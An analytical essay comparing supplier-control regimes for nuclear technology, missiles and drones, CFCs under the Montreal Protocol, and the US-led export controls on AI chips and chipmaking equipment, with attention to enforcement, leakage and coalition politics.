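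This was backfilling by an outsider, but Gheorghe treats the episode as evidence that the suppliers' group worked well, because states that wanted enrichment technology could get it only from other outcasts, and few dared to try. She has a point that there were few customers. But the network also bought parts and machine tools in countries that belonged to the group, and it operated for more than fifteen years. She also claims that Pakistani centrifuges enabled North Korea to become a nuclear-weapon state. North Korea's first test, in 2006, used plutonium from a reactor it had built itself, so better control of Khan would not have prevented it.

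### An exemption for India and an offer to Saudi Arabia

The United States secured the largest exception to the suppliers' rules. Since 1992 the guidelines had barred most nuclear sales to India, because it would not open all its plants to inspection. In 2005 President George W. Bush offered India civil nuclear cooperation, partly because he wanted it as a counterweight to China. India agreed to place 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection and remained free to use the other eight as it chose. On 6 September 2008 the suppliers' group granted India an exemption. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand had insisted on stricter terms but relented under heavy American pressure.

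American companies gained little from the exemption. They had built India's first nuclear power station in the 1960s, but they feared liability for accidents and by 2025 had built no new reactors there under the exemption, while Russia was building several. China meanwhile sold more reactors to Pakistan, saying that a contract signed before it joined the group in 2004 allowed the sales. Other members disputed this, but the exemption for India had weakened their position, since Pakistan, like India, had stayed out of the treaty and tested bombs.

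The United States is now considering easier terms for nuclear cooperation with Saudi Arabia. In 2009 it persuaded the United Arab Emirates to give up enrichment and reprocessing in return for such cooperation, an arrangement that officials called the gold standard. Saudi Arabia has refused to do the same. Its crown prince said in 2018 that the country would build a bomb if Iran did.

In November 2025 the United States and Saudi Arabia said they had finished negotiating a civil nuclear agreement. According to press accounts in February 2026, a Trump administration report to Congress indicated that the agreement might allow uranium enrichment in Saudi Arabia. The agreement would also not require Saudi Arabia to accept the Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors access to places a country has not declared. Instead, the two governments would agree on their own inspections.

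Supporters of the agreement argue that if the United States refuses, Saudi Arabia will buy from China or Russia and Washington will have no say. Suppliers made the same argument about India in the 1950s. The argument is stronger for reactors, which several countries would gladly sell, than for enrichment plants, which no major supplier has been offering to build for Saudi Arabia without strict conditions.

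### Why Moscow helped Washington

*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) explains how the United States and the Soviet Union came to enforce the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty together despite being enemies. Some scholars see the treaty as a fair exchange between states with the bomb and states without it, while others see it as a cartel that the superpowers forced on everyone else. The paper's game-theoretic model combines the two views. In the model, most states comply willingly because they would rather live in a world with few nuclear powers, but a few want the bomb anyway, and the superpowers must work together to stop them.

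In an invented example, each superpower gains 30 if no other state gets the bomb, and stopping one determined state takes resources worth 8. A superpower acting alone would find it worthwhile to stop three such states, but not four. If the two superpowers split the burden equally, they would find it worthwhile to stop seven, but not eight. Coercion is therefore worthwhile for them only if the bargain satisfies nearly all the other states.

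Cooperation also protects Washington and Moscow from each other. If Washington restrained its allies while Moscow armed its own, Washington would only weaken its side. In the 1950s both governments had expected to gain by helping selected clients towards the bomb. Coe and Vaynman argue that they changed their minds because France and China became more defiant allies once they had nuclear programmes.

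The clearest case came in August 1977, when a Soviet satellite detected preparations for a nuclear test in South Africa's Kalahari desert. The Soviet Union told the United States, which confirmed the finding, and both governments and several others pressed South Africa to cancel the test. South Africa cancelled it but went on to build six bombs in secret, which it dismantled around 1990.

India's test in 1974 fits the theory less well, because Moscow did not criticise it. The historian Leopoldo Nuti thinks the Soviet Union cared mainly about West Germany (Maddux and Macdonald 2017, *Article Review Forum 68*). A Soviet diplomat had said in the 1960s that the treaty "is directed against the FRG" (West Germany) and that an Indian bomb would cause no serious international tension. By 1974 a nuclear India was useful to Moscow against China.

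American policy was just as selective. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Washington needed Pakistan as a base for supplying the Afghan resistance. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, said of the American objection to Pakistan's nuclear programme that "we will now set that aside for the time being". Nuti concludes that both superpowers enforced non-proliferation when they had no more urgent priority. Coe and Vaynman's theory allows for exceptions, but each one makes it less certain that superpower cooperation, rather than the treaty's general popularity, kept the number of nuclear states low.

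### Rivalry and the nuclear market

Gheorghe focuses on the sellers, and compiled records of who supplied 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment or reprocessing plants. In her theory, sellers who compete offer better equipment, lower prices and looser conditions. The great powers want to stop this competition, but can do so only when there are few great powers and they are not too hostile to one another. Each additional great power can block a rule or shelter an offender. She divides the record into three periods.

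| Period | Great powers | States that acquired the bomb | States that gave it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1974 | Two, in intense rivalry | 7 | 0 |
| 1975–1990 | Two, in milder rivalry | 2 | 0 |
| 1991–2014 | One | 1 | 1 |

The totals fit her theory, but they rest on only ten states. The first seven include the United States, which bought nothing on any market, and Britain and the Soviet Union, which relied mostly on wartime research and their own laboratories. Calling 1975 to 1990 a period of mild rivalry is also questionable, because it includes the war in Afghanistan and the nuclear tension of the early 1980s. The suppliers' group held no full meetings between 1978 and 1991. Its published rules stayed in force, but much of the restraint in those years must have come from direct pressure by Washington and Moscow, which fits Coe and Vaynman's account better than one centred on the group.

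Other scholars focus on buyers' motives. In *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, Monteiro and Alexandre Debs argue that a state builds the bomb only if it faces a grave threat and no ally offers reliable protection. This explains why West Germany and Japan didn't build one, though they easily could have. It also offers another explanation for why Romania gave up its nuclear ambitions after a revolution overthrew Nicolae Ceaușescu in 1989. Gheorghe credits American control of the market, but the new government had also lost interest in Ceaușescu's plans.

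India's exemption is a more serious difficulty for Gheorghe. She expects the rules to be strongest when one great power dominates, because no rival can then obstruct its efforts to discipline the other suppliers. In 2008 the United States was still dominant, but it used that position to make the group waive a central rule, and no one can discipline a dominant power that does this.

Her account of the present is more persuasive. In 2019 she predicted that Saudi Arabia would play suppliers against one another, and that the United States and Russia would relax their conditions to avoid losing the business to China. The American position in early 2026 looks much like what she predicted. She also predicted a sharp rise in the number of nuclear states, which has not happened. Bryan Early, who reviewed the article for H-Diplo/ISSF, thought it was too soon to judge her forecast.

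Petrovics (2026), in *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, shares the concern that rivalry among the United States, China and Russia is weakening the cooperation on which the rules depended. China's choices matter most. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union had allies to restrain and a divided Germany to worry about. China has fewer allies, and its closest partners, Pakistan and North Korea, already have nuclear weapons. It may therefore have less to gain from joint enforcement than the Soviet Union did.

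### Nine nuclear states

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. There were six by 1970, counting Israel, and seven after India's test. Today there are nine: the five that the treaty recognises, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Stafford and Trager cite an estimate that about forty countries could build nuclear weapons.

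The forecasts were wrong partly because they treated every capable country as a likely builder. Many of the forty never wanted the bomb or relied on an American guarantee. The suppliers' agreement deserves credit only for restraining states that wanted the bomb and could not easily make the material themselves. South Korea belongs in that group, and Libya probably does too. Pakistan shows that a determined state can build a bomb despite the rules, though it took more than a decade.

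### The 500-kilogram threshold

In 1987, the United States and six allies set up the Missile Technology Control Regime to extend supplier restraint to missiles. It now has 35 members, including Russia. Like the nuclear group, it is an understanding about export rules rather than a treaty, and each government makes its own licensing decisions.

The Missile Technology Control Regime's strictest rule applies to missiles and unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Members promise a "strong presumption of denial", meaning they will rarely approve such exports. The founders chose 500 kilograms as the approximate weight of a simple nuclear warhead, and 300 kilometres as a distance that mattered in likely regional wars. Because range can be traded for payload, a craft that carries 700 kilograms for 250 kilometres still counts if it could carry 500 kilograms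 for 300. Members judge sales of smaller systems case by case.

In 1987 an unmanned aircraft that carried a weapon was in practice a cruise missile, which flies to its target and explodes there. The armed drones that the United States began using in 2001 return to base. But the American Reaper is far over the threshold, because it can carry about 1,700 kilograms for more than 1,800 kilometres. The earlier Predator carries about 200 kilograms and falls below it.

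Israel is not a member but has said since the early 1990s that it follows the guidelines. It still supplied about 61 per cent of all drones exported between 1985 and 2014, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), while the United States supplied 24 per cent. Most of these drones were unarmed. China applied to join in 2004, but the members turned it down because they doubted its control over missile exports. It says it follows similar rules, but no member can hold it to them.

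### The buyers Washington refused

For years the United States sold armed drones to very few countries. Britain received them in 2007, and a few other NATO allies followed. Jordan, Iraq, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, all American partners, turned to China. SIPRI counted 10 armed drones exported by China to two countries in 2009–2013 and 153 to thirteen countries in 2014–2018. The United States exported five in the second period, all to Britain.

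| Supplier | Position in the missile regime | Some buyers of its armed drones |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Member | Britain, France, Italy, India |
| Turkey | Member | Azerbaijan, Ethiopia, Poland, Qatar, Ukraine |
| Israel | Outside, but adheres | Azerbaijan, Germany |
| China | Outside | Egypt, Iraq, Jordan, Nigeria, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates |
| Iran | Outside | Ethiopia, Russia, Sudan |

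The regime would have allowed most of China's sales even if China had been a member, so gaps in membership do not explain them. According to their manufacturers, the CH-4 can carry about 345 kilograms and the Wing Loong II about 480, just under the limit. The United States also refused some sales that the rules did not require it to refuse. Jordan, for example, had reportedly asked for an export version of the Predator, which was not subject to the regime's presumption of refusal. American officials were worried about how buyers would use drones and about preserving Israel's military advantage over its neighbours.

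Turkey also wanted American armed drones, but members of Congress blocked the sale. A Turkish company, Baykar, developed the much smaller TB2, which carries about 150 kilograms. In 2020, after Azerbaijan used the TB2 against Armenian forces, Canada stopped exporting the drone's camera system, and Turkey replaced it with a domestic one. Turkey has exported armed drones while remaining a member in good standing of the suppliers' agreement. According to a dataset from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Turkey has made roughly two thirds of armed-drone sales since 2018, China about a quarter and the United States less than a tenth.

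### The reinterpretations of 2020 and 2025

American manufacturers complained that the regime's rules lost them sales without keeping drones from anyone. The first Trump administration asked the regime's members to relax the rule for slower aircraft, but they did not reach the necessary consensus. In July 2020 the administration acted alone, announcing that it would treat large drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres per hour as if they were under the threshold. The Reaper is much slower than that, while many cruise missiles are faster. That November the administration approved the sale of up to 18 armed drones of the Reaper family to the United Arab Emirates, though the wider arms package later stalled.

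In September 2025 the second Trump administration went further and said it would review exports of large drones as it does those of fighter aircraft, not missiles. Reuters reported that Saudi Arabia had asked for more than a hundred of the drones. The change is defensible because members may already sell fighters that carry far heavier bombs than a Reaper. But the text of the guidelines still covers unmanned aircraft, and the United States reinterpreted it without the other members' consent. Russia, or any other member, can now cite that precedent when it wants to sell something the rules discourage.

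### Did restraint delay the spread of drones?

*Who's Prone to Drone?* (2022), by Michael Horowitz, Joshua Schwartz and Matthew Fuhrmann, examines the spread of armed drones. Before China entered the market in 2011, only the United States, Britain and Israel had them. Eighteen more countries acquired them by 2019, and eleven of those bought from China. The United States had already been using armed drones for a decade by 2011, yet few other countries had them, so American and Israeli restraint may have slowed their spread. It is hard to say by how much, because Chinese companies also needed those years to develop drones worth selling.

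After 2011, American refusals to sell armed drones mostly shifted sales to other suppliers. The refusals did keep the best drones scarce, and the substitutes were sometimes poor. Jordan put its Chinese drones up for sale in 2019, only a few years after buying them. But the United States lost influence as well as contracts. Buyers of American weapons accept conditions on their use and depend on American spare parts, while Chinese sellers asked for much less. The United Arab Emirates used Chinese drones for air strikes in Libya, where a United Nations arms embargo was in force.

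The missile regime has worked better against the weapons it was founded to control. In the early 1990s American pressure, supported by the regime's rules, helped end the Condor II, a ballistic missile that Argentina had been developing with Egypt and Iraq. Large rockets need engines and guidance systems that few countries could make, but a medium-sized armed drone needs only a light aircraft engine, a camera, a radio link and a small guided bomb, which a competent aircraft industry can assemble within a few years. The seven governments that met in London in 1975 could refuse to sell most of what a country needed to buy for a nuclear bomb, while no comparable group has ever controlled the parts of a drone.

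## CFCs: a ban that outsiders chose to join

Many countries could make chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), just as many can now make armed drones. Manufacturers used these synthetic gases in refrigerators, air conditioners, aerosol sprays and insulating foam. But CFCs destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that shields people from ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer and cataracts. In September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of CFCs. The protocol has been more successful than any arms agreement. Every member of the United Nations later ratified it, according to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*, and the phase-out was complete in developed countries by 1995 and worldwide by 2010.

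### Why firms sold CFCs

General Motors' laboratories discovered CFCs in the 1920s. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) explains that the gases were not poisonous and cost little to make, which gave them clear advantages over earlier refrigerants. They became a billion-dollar-a-year business led by the American company DuPont, which had more than half of American capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's in the mid-1970s.

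In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine there. A single chlorine atom can destroy many ozone molecules. CFCs from any country spread around the world, so a country that gave them up would bear the whole cost and share the benefit with everyone else. In the 1970s American consumers, and then the federal government, turned against CFCs in aerosols, while European governments let their firms keep selling them. American producers lost an estimated 20 per cent of the world market as a result.

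In 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica that nobody had predicted. Governments agreed on the treaty two years later.

### What the treaty required

The original text of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1990) contains a minimum participation rule. The treaty could take effect only when at least eleven states had ratified it and those states accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption in 1986. The consumption threshold was hard to meet without both the United States and the European Community, the largest consumers, so neither risked cutting back alone. By the end of 1988, 29 states and the Community had ratified, and the treaty took effect on 1 January 1989.

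Members had to freeze their consumption of the five main CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it to 80 per cent of that level from July 1993 and to 50 per cent from July 1998. The treaty limited both production and consumption, which it defined as production plus imports minus exports. A limit on production alone would have let a member close its own factories and buy from an outsider.

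The members could also speed up these cuts without negotiating a new treaty. If consensus failed, a two-thirds majority that accounted for at least half of the members' consumption could bind all members, including those that voted no. In 1990 the members agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to the start of 1996. In the Wassenaar Arrangement, by contrast, any single member can block changes to the export lists.

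From 1990 members could not import CFCs from non-members. They also agreed to stop importing products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators, and to consider banning imports of goods made with CFCs, such as electronic parts cleaned with them. The original text only discouraged rich members from exporting CFCs to non-members, by counting such exports against their own allowances from 1993. In 1990 the members replaced this with a ban on those exports.

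An outsider could avoid the import bans if it reported its data and the members agreed that it was complying with the treaty's limits and trade rules. The bans therefore penalized states that kept using CFCs freely, whatever their reason for not signing. Rich states could not gain by waiting, because a latecomer immediately had to meet the limits that already applied to the founding members.

Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person a year could put off each step by ten years. *Who will win the ozone game?* argues that this delay made the agreement unstable. A poor state could expand its CFC industry for a decade, and using more CFCs between 1995 and 1997 would raise its later allowance, up to the 0.3-kilogram ceiling. However, it could not use the delay and then leave when the cuts began, because the treaty let it give notice of withdrawal only four years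 after it had taken on the limits.

In 1990 the members added a fund that pays poorer members' costs of complying. Rich countries contribute according to the scale the United Nations uses for its own budget. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, reports that contributions had reached $2.27 billion by July 2007.

### India and China

India and China did not sign the Montreal Protocol in 1987. They used only a few per cent of the world's CFCs, but they had more than a third of its people, and more of them could soon afford refrigerators. At 0.3 kilograms per person, the treaty's limit for developing countries, the two would have used about 600,000 tonnes a year, roughly half of what the whole world used in 1986, and outside the treaty they had no limit.

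India and China argued that rich countries had caused the damage and should pay for the remedy. The 1987 treaty committed its members only to "facilitate" aid. In 1990 the members created a fund with a budget of $160 million for its first three years, and promised another $80 million if India and China joined the treaty. China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992.

A subsidy lets the trade bans start to work while the coalition is still fairly small. Suppose, for example, that giving up CFCs would cost a state 10, and that losing all its foreign trade in the affected goods would cost it 12. If we ignore the benefit to the ozone layer, the state will join only once members account for five sixths of that trade. If the fund pays 6 of the 10, the state will join once their share reaches one third.

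Staying out also meant investing in a technology that the leading firms were abandoning. Treaty members agreed to discourage exports of CFC technology to outsiders and to give no new subsidies for exporting CFC plants to them. In 1999 the fund agreed to pay China $150 million and India $82 million to end their remaining CFC production. East Timor's ratification in September 2009 made membership universal.

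### Barrett's case for the treaty's design

Scott Barrett thinks the design of the Montreal Protocol made a great difference. Its bans on trade with non-members hurt outsiders more as membership grew, so states that would otherwise have had reason to free-ride wanted to join if enough others did.

Barrett argues that the threat to cut off trade was credible because of leakage, the movement of production from members to outsiders. If members had kept buying refrigerators from countries that still used CFCs, their own firms would have lost business and the ozone layer would have gained little. Members therefore had their own reasons to impose the trade ban, though he says they never had to. Barrett (1998) points out in *A Theory of International Cooperation* that the Kyoto Protocol on climate change had no similar penalty for staying out.

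Some statistical evidence supports his account. Wagner (2016) used the dates on which states ratified the treaty to estimate how they influenced one another. According to *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019), Wagner showed that early ratifications caused other states to ratify because of the trade restrictions.

Barrett and Dannenberg also tested in a laboratory whether groups do better when they make trade depend on contributions to a common good. Groups tried this link more often when any one player could impose it, but they were more likely to coordinate, and earned more overall, when it took effect only if enough players to pass the tipping point voted for it. A trade penalty may therefore need a participation rule like Montreal's to work well.

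The trade measures probably mattered most to exporters. South Korea, which sold electronics and cars to members, joined in 1992. Taiwan could not join because most governments do not recognise it as a state. It could get no money from the fund, but it still phased out CFCs on the schedule for rich countries.

### The case for substitutes and self-interest

Others give more of the credit to the chemical companies. By the 1980s CFCs were no longer very profitable for DuPont. The loss of the American aerosol market had left the industry with more factories than it needed, and for more than a decade prices had not risen faster than inflation. The substitutes required advanced chemistry and hundreds of millions of dollars in investment. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont could therefore expect fewer competitors and higher margins.

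In June 1986 two DuPont scientists began a review, which found that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. That September, a year before the treaty, DuPont publicly supported international limits. *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995* (Smith, 1998) dates the expiry of the CFC patents to the 1940s, which is evidence against some observers' suspicion that expiring patents explained the change.

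DuPont's choices also affected how quickly governments tightened the treaty. In March 1988, nine months before the treaty took effect, the company announced that it would phase out all CFC production, as a case study from the business school INSEAD (2026) recounts. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, reports that DuPont spent more than $30 million on substitutes in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989. In 1988 observers did not expect commercial production of HFC-134a, a leading substitute, before 1993, but a year later DuPont promised it by the end of 1990. Falkner argues that such decisions set the limits of what governments thought they could demand.

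But companies expected to sell the substitutes for five to ten times the price of the main CFCs, Maxwell and Briscoe report. DuPont had stopped funding its research on substitutes in the early 1980s because no customer would pay so much while CFCs remained available. The higher price did little harm to buyers, since the gas was only a small part of a refrigerator's cost, but the companies needed governments to create the market. DuPont's interest in substitutes helped bring about the treaty that made them worth selling.

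Self-interest also explains much of the United States' behavior. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, Sunstein (2011) argues that the country accepted the Montreal Protocol and rejected the Kyoto Protocol because of what each seemed likely to cost and deliver. The US Environmental Protection Agency had estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and yield about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The estimated benefits were about $1.4 trillion even if the United States acted alone. These figures depend heavily on how one values lives saved decades later, but the gap between costs and benefits is so wide that the United States had little reason to free-ride.

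A comparison with Kyoto can't easily settle the argument, because the two treaties differed both in design and in what they required of their members. Barrett concedes that conditions for protecting the ozone layer were "unusually favourable". The companies' interests help explain why the rich countries moved first and so fast. They explain much less well why India and China joined, since the profits from the new chemicals would go mainly to Western firms. The fund was probably decisive for those two countries, which had known about the trade bans since 1987 but joined only after the members had offered money.

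### Smuggled refrigerant

The ten-year delay produced a black market. From 1996, companies in rich countries could no longer make CFCs for most uses in their home markets, but tens of millions of American cars still had air conditioners that needed them. Factories in developing countries could still make them legally, and Russia had not yet stopped production. Smugglers often labelled new CFCs as recycled gas, which rich countries still allowed. Estimates of smuggling in the mid-1990s range from 10,000 to 20,000 tonnes a year, and officials in Miami ranked CFCs second to cocaine by value among smuggled goods.

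In 1997 members agreed to license all imports and exports, a rule now in Article 4B of UNEP's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*. Donor countries also paid Russia to close its CFC factories, which it did in 2000. The smuggling faded as suppliers closed and the old equipment wore out.

### Illegal CFC-11 in eastern China

The largest known breach came after the worldwide ban. CFC-11, which manufacturers had used to make foam, stays in the air for about fifty years, so scientists can estimate how fast its concentration should fall once production stops. If it falls more slowly, they can estimate new emissions from the difference. In May 2018 Montzka and colleagues reported that the fall had slowed by about half after 2012. The concentration had also risen in the northern hemisphere relative to the southern, which pointed to a source in the north.

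*Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* puts the rise in emissions at about 30 per cent, or roughly 15,000 tonnes a year (plus or minus 5,000). It concludes that only new production in violation of the treaty could explain an increase that large.

A year later Rigby and colleagues located much of the source. Monitoring stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma had recorded bursts of CFC-11 when the wind blew from eastern China. The researchers combined these measurements with models of how air moves and estimated that the region had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. Most of the increase came from in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces.

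*A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* attributes around 60 per cent of the global increase in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China. It also reports high emissions there of two related chemicals that escape when factories make CFC-11, so the region may have been producing the gas as well as using it. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already found Chinese foam makers that admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

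China began inspecting foam factories in 2018. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to about 52,000 tonnes, close to their average for 2008–2012. Most of the remaining emissions probably came from old foam and equipment. Scientists took more than five years to report the breach and another year to trace it. Emissions returned to their earlier level about seven years after they started to rise.

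The monitoring has gaps. The stations could trace the gas to eastern China because they stood downwind of it, and no one has located the rest of the increase as precisely. *Joint inference of CFC lifetimes and banks suggests previously unidentified emissions* describes how uncertainty about leaks from old equipment makes illegal production harder to measure. The treaty also lets companies make CFCs as ingredients for other chemicals. *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product* finds signs of unreported growth in this production.

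### What a strategic technology lacks

People who bought refrigerators wanted cold food and did not care which gas kept it cold. Many CFC substitutes warm the climate, but they did the same job without destroying much ozone. A state that wants a strategic technology usually wants an advantage over its rivals, so a safe substitute would have to provide the same security or power without threatening anyone else. No one has found such a substitute for battleships or nuclear weapons.

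The harm from CFCs also builds up gradually. The rise in yearly emissions in the 2010s equalled less than 2 per cent of the world's CFC use in 1986. Illegal production was larger than this rise, because most of the gas stays in the foam at first, but members could stop it before it did much damage. A violator also gained only cheaper foam, so the other members had no reason to start using CFCs again in self-defence. With a strategic technology, however, a single violator may gain a decisive lead in less time than it took to find the illegal CFC-11.

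The trade bans worked because CFCs went into goods that countries wanted to export. A government that wants a technology for its own armed forces loses much less when foreigners refuse to buy products made with it. Coalition members would have to threaten to cut off other trade, which would cost them more and would not protect their own firms from competitors that ignored the ban.

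## AI chip controls: allies, third countries and the coalition's own leader

Since October 2022 the United States has barred sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and it has persuaded or pressed several allies to restrict their sales too. Members give up sales but remain free to build whatever AI they like, so the coalition resembles CoCom much more than the Montreal Protocol. The United States, which leads the coalition, has also reversed its own rules more often than any ally has.

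### Why so few countries control the supply

An AI chip performs the vast number of multiplications needed to train and run an AI model. The American companies Nvidia and AMD design most of the leading chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of them, using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Each chip also needs stacks of fast memory beside it, called high-bandwidth memory. Nearly all of that memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

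Lithography machines print circuits with light. The finest detail they can print depends on the light's wavelength divided by the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older type, use a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an aperture of 1.35, a ratio of 143. Standard extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres and 0.33, a ratio of 41, so they can print details about three and a half times finer in one exposure. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, prints finer details with DUV machines by exposing the same layer several times, but each extra exposure takes time and spoils some of the chips.

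China needs every step in this chain, so refusing to supply one step hinders all the others. The coalition needs only the Netherlands to block sales of EUV machines. But American and Japanese firms compete to sell the tools that etch circuits or deposit thin films, so a ban by only one of those countries would mostly shift sales to the other.

Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over certain goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. TSMC's factories use many American tools, so the rule binds TSMC whether or not Taiwan has signed any agreement.

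### How a US rule became a coalition

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export control office, released the first broad rules on chip exports. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes them as controls on advanced computing chips, chipmaking equipment and uses in supercomputers. They also stopped Americans from supporting advanced Chinese chip factories without a licence.

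The United States imposed its controls before its allies had agreed to follow. American toolmakers lost business at once, while ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron could keep selling, so the United States had a strong reason to recruit the Dutch and Japanese governments. In January 2023 the three governments reached an understanding in Washington but published no text, and each then wrote its own rules.

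| In force | Government | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Netherlands | No EUV machines for China |
| October 2022 | United States | Advanced AI chips, chipmaking tools, support by Americans |
| July 2023 | Japan | 23 types of chipmaking equipment |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | Newer DUV machines and some other tools |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | Two older DUV models, which Washington had already restricted |
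| December 2024 | United States | High-bandwidth memory and more tools |
| April 2025 | Netherlands | Some measuring and inspection equipment |

The allies also influenced the United States, which added more chipmaking equipment to its own list in October 2023. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) calls this an apparent attempt to match the Japanese and Dutch restrictions. The American memory controls of December 2024 mainly affected South Korean firms, though South Korea had issued no matching rule. *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, describes these controls as closing a potential loophole. Samsung and SK Hynix could do little to resist because they run large memory factories in China and need American permission to bring advanced tools into them.

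The allies' firms had a great deal to lose, because China accounted for more than 40 per cent of Tokyo Electron's sales in the year to March 2024 and 36 per cent of ASML's in 2024. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay critical of the controls, argues that Washington dragged Japan and the Netherlands into the contest against their will, which is largely right. It also puts the cost to the world's chip industry at hundreds of billions of dollars, which is hard to reconcile with the allies' early sales, because the controls at first produced a boom.

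### How chips and computing still reached China

Chinese companies bought as much as they could before each rule took effect. ASML's sales to China rose from about €2.9 billion in 2022 to €7.3 billion in 2023 and €10.2 billion in 2024. Most of the machines it sold were still legal to export, and the Dutch government let ASML deliver some of the newly restricted ones until the end of 2023. Machines delivered in that period can make chips for many years.

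Companies stockpiled chips too. The 2022 rule restricted chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data with other chips at high speed, so Nvidia introduced the A800 and H800, which were about as powerful as its best chips but had slower connections. Chinese internet companies had ordered about $5 billion worth of them by August 2023. That October the United States replaced its connection-speed test with one based on processing power per unit of chip area. Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, obtained more than two million processors from TSMC through intermediaries before TSMC cut off the supply in late 2024, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

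Smuggling is harder to measure. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Court cases give firmer but smaller figures. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers worth about $390 million, and in December American prosecutors described a scheme to export Nvidia chips worth $160 million.

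Lithography machines are too large and too dependent on their maker to smuggle easily. IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026) reports that Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told ASML in June 2026 that the US government feared one of its top machines had reached China. ASML replied that it had never shipped an EUV machine to China, and no one has published evidence for the claim.

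The machines that ASML sold legally to China still need its engineers and spare parts. Much of this servicing continues, which keeps China's stockpiled machines productive. It is the only gap in the controls that governments could close after the machines have been sold. A bill before the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would let the United States block ASML from selling or servicing its DUV machines in China. Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* that these machines account for about a fifth of ASML's expected 2026 revenue, and warns that ending maintenance could stall a large part of the world's chip production. When China blocked exports of simple chips made by the Dutch company Nexperia in 2025, carmakers around the world ran short within weeks.

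Chinese companies can rent the chips they are not allowed to buy. In January 2025 the analyst Dylan Patel said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle, Google and other American cloud companies. He also said that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data centre capacity over a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and that much of it served Chinese companies. Renting was mostly legal because the controls covered shipments of chips, and a customer in Beijing could use a computer in Malaysia remotely.

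Finally, China makes its own chips. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with an SMIC processor more advanced than many American officials had thought SMIC could make in quantity. In June 2025 a US official told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Private analysts gave much higher figures, partly because Huawei still had its stock of TSMC processors.

### The Gulf states and Malaysia

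A host country has little reason of its own to turn Chinese customers away. If Malaysia refuses them, it loses construction, rent and jobs, and the customers may go to Thailand or Indonesia. The security benefit goes to the United States, which therefore has to pay or threaten the host, or control the chips before they arrive.

The Gulf states have money and cheap energy, and they want to become centres of AI. They also sell oil to China and have used Huawei equipment for years. Since October 2023 American companies have needed licences to ship advanced chips to most of the Middle East, which gave Washington something to bargain with. G42, an Emirati AI company, agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a data centre complex in Abu Dhabi that would eventually use five gigawatts.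 That November Washington allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi company, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips.

Supporters count these deals as a success for the coalition because they tie the Gulf states to American suppliers. But the chips are under the jurisdiction of foreign governments that have other partners, and Washington must trust those governments to monitor the customers. Each data centre the Gulf states build also increases their bargaining power.

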